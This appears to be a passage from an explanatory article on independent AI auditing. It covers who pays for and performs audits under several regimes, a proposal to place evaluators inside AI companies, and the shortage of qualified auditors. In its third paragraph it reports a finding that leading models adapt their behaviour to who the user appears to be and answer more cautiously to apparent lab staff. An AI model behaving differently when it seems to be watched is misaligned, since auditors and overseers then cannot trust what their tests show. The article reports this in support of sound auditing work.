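Under New York's law, the employer pays the auditor and decides whether to post the result. Under the AI Act, the provider pays to assess itself. Under the GSA clause, the buyer does the testing, which removes the conflict of interest but helps only buyers with enough staff to do it. Under the Carnegie proposal, researchers independent of both provider and buyer would do the testing, if someone else will fund them.

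In September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators of the most advanced models should work inside AI companies, with access like that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish. For *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked experts about the idea. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to staff more than to documents, since a million documents are as useless as none. But he also fears that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Amodei's plan would let Anthropic black out security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary passages, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle, expects decisions about what to black out to be political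 and commercial.

Those auditors look mainly for dangerous abilities and behaviour, which are harder to test for than a gap in results between two names. Bias auditors can do much of their work from outside, so they can avoid most of the office friendships. But both kinds of auditor face a problem that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, reported in August 2026: leading models adapt their behaviour to who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. An auditor should therefore send her test applications through the retailer's ordinary system, where nothing distinguishes them from real ones.

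There is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of an advanced model, and qualified people are scarce. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, which few auditors could manage for even one large developer. The shortage matters less for repeat bias tests, because software can run the same paired test on each new version, check for changes and keep the betting account. It matters more when a hiring tool gains a new function, such as looking applicants up online. Someone who understands both the software and hiring then has to work out which applicants the function could harm and write a new test before the next version arrives.
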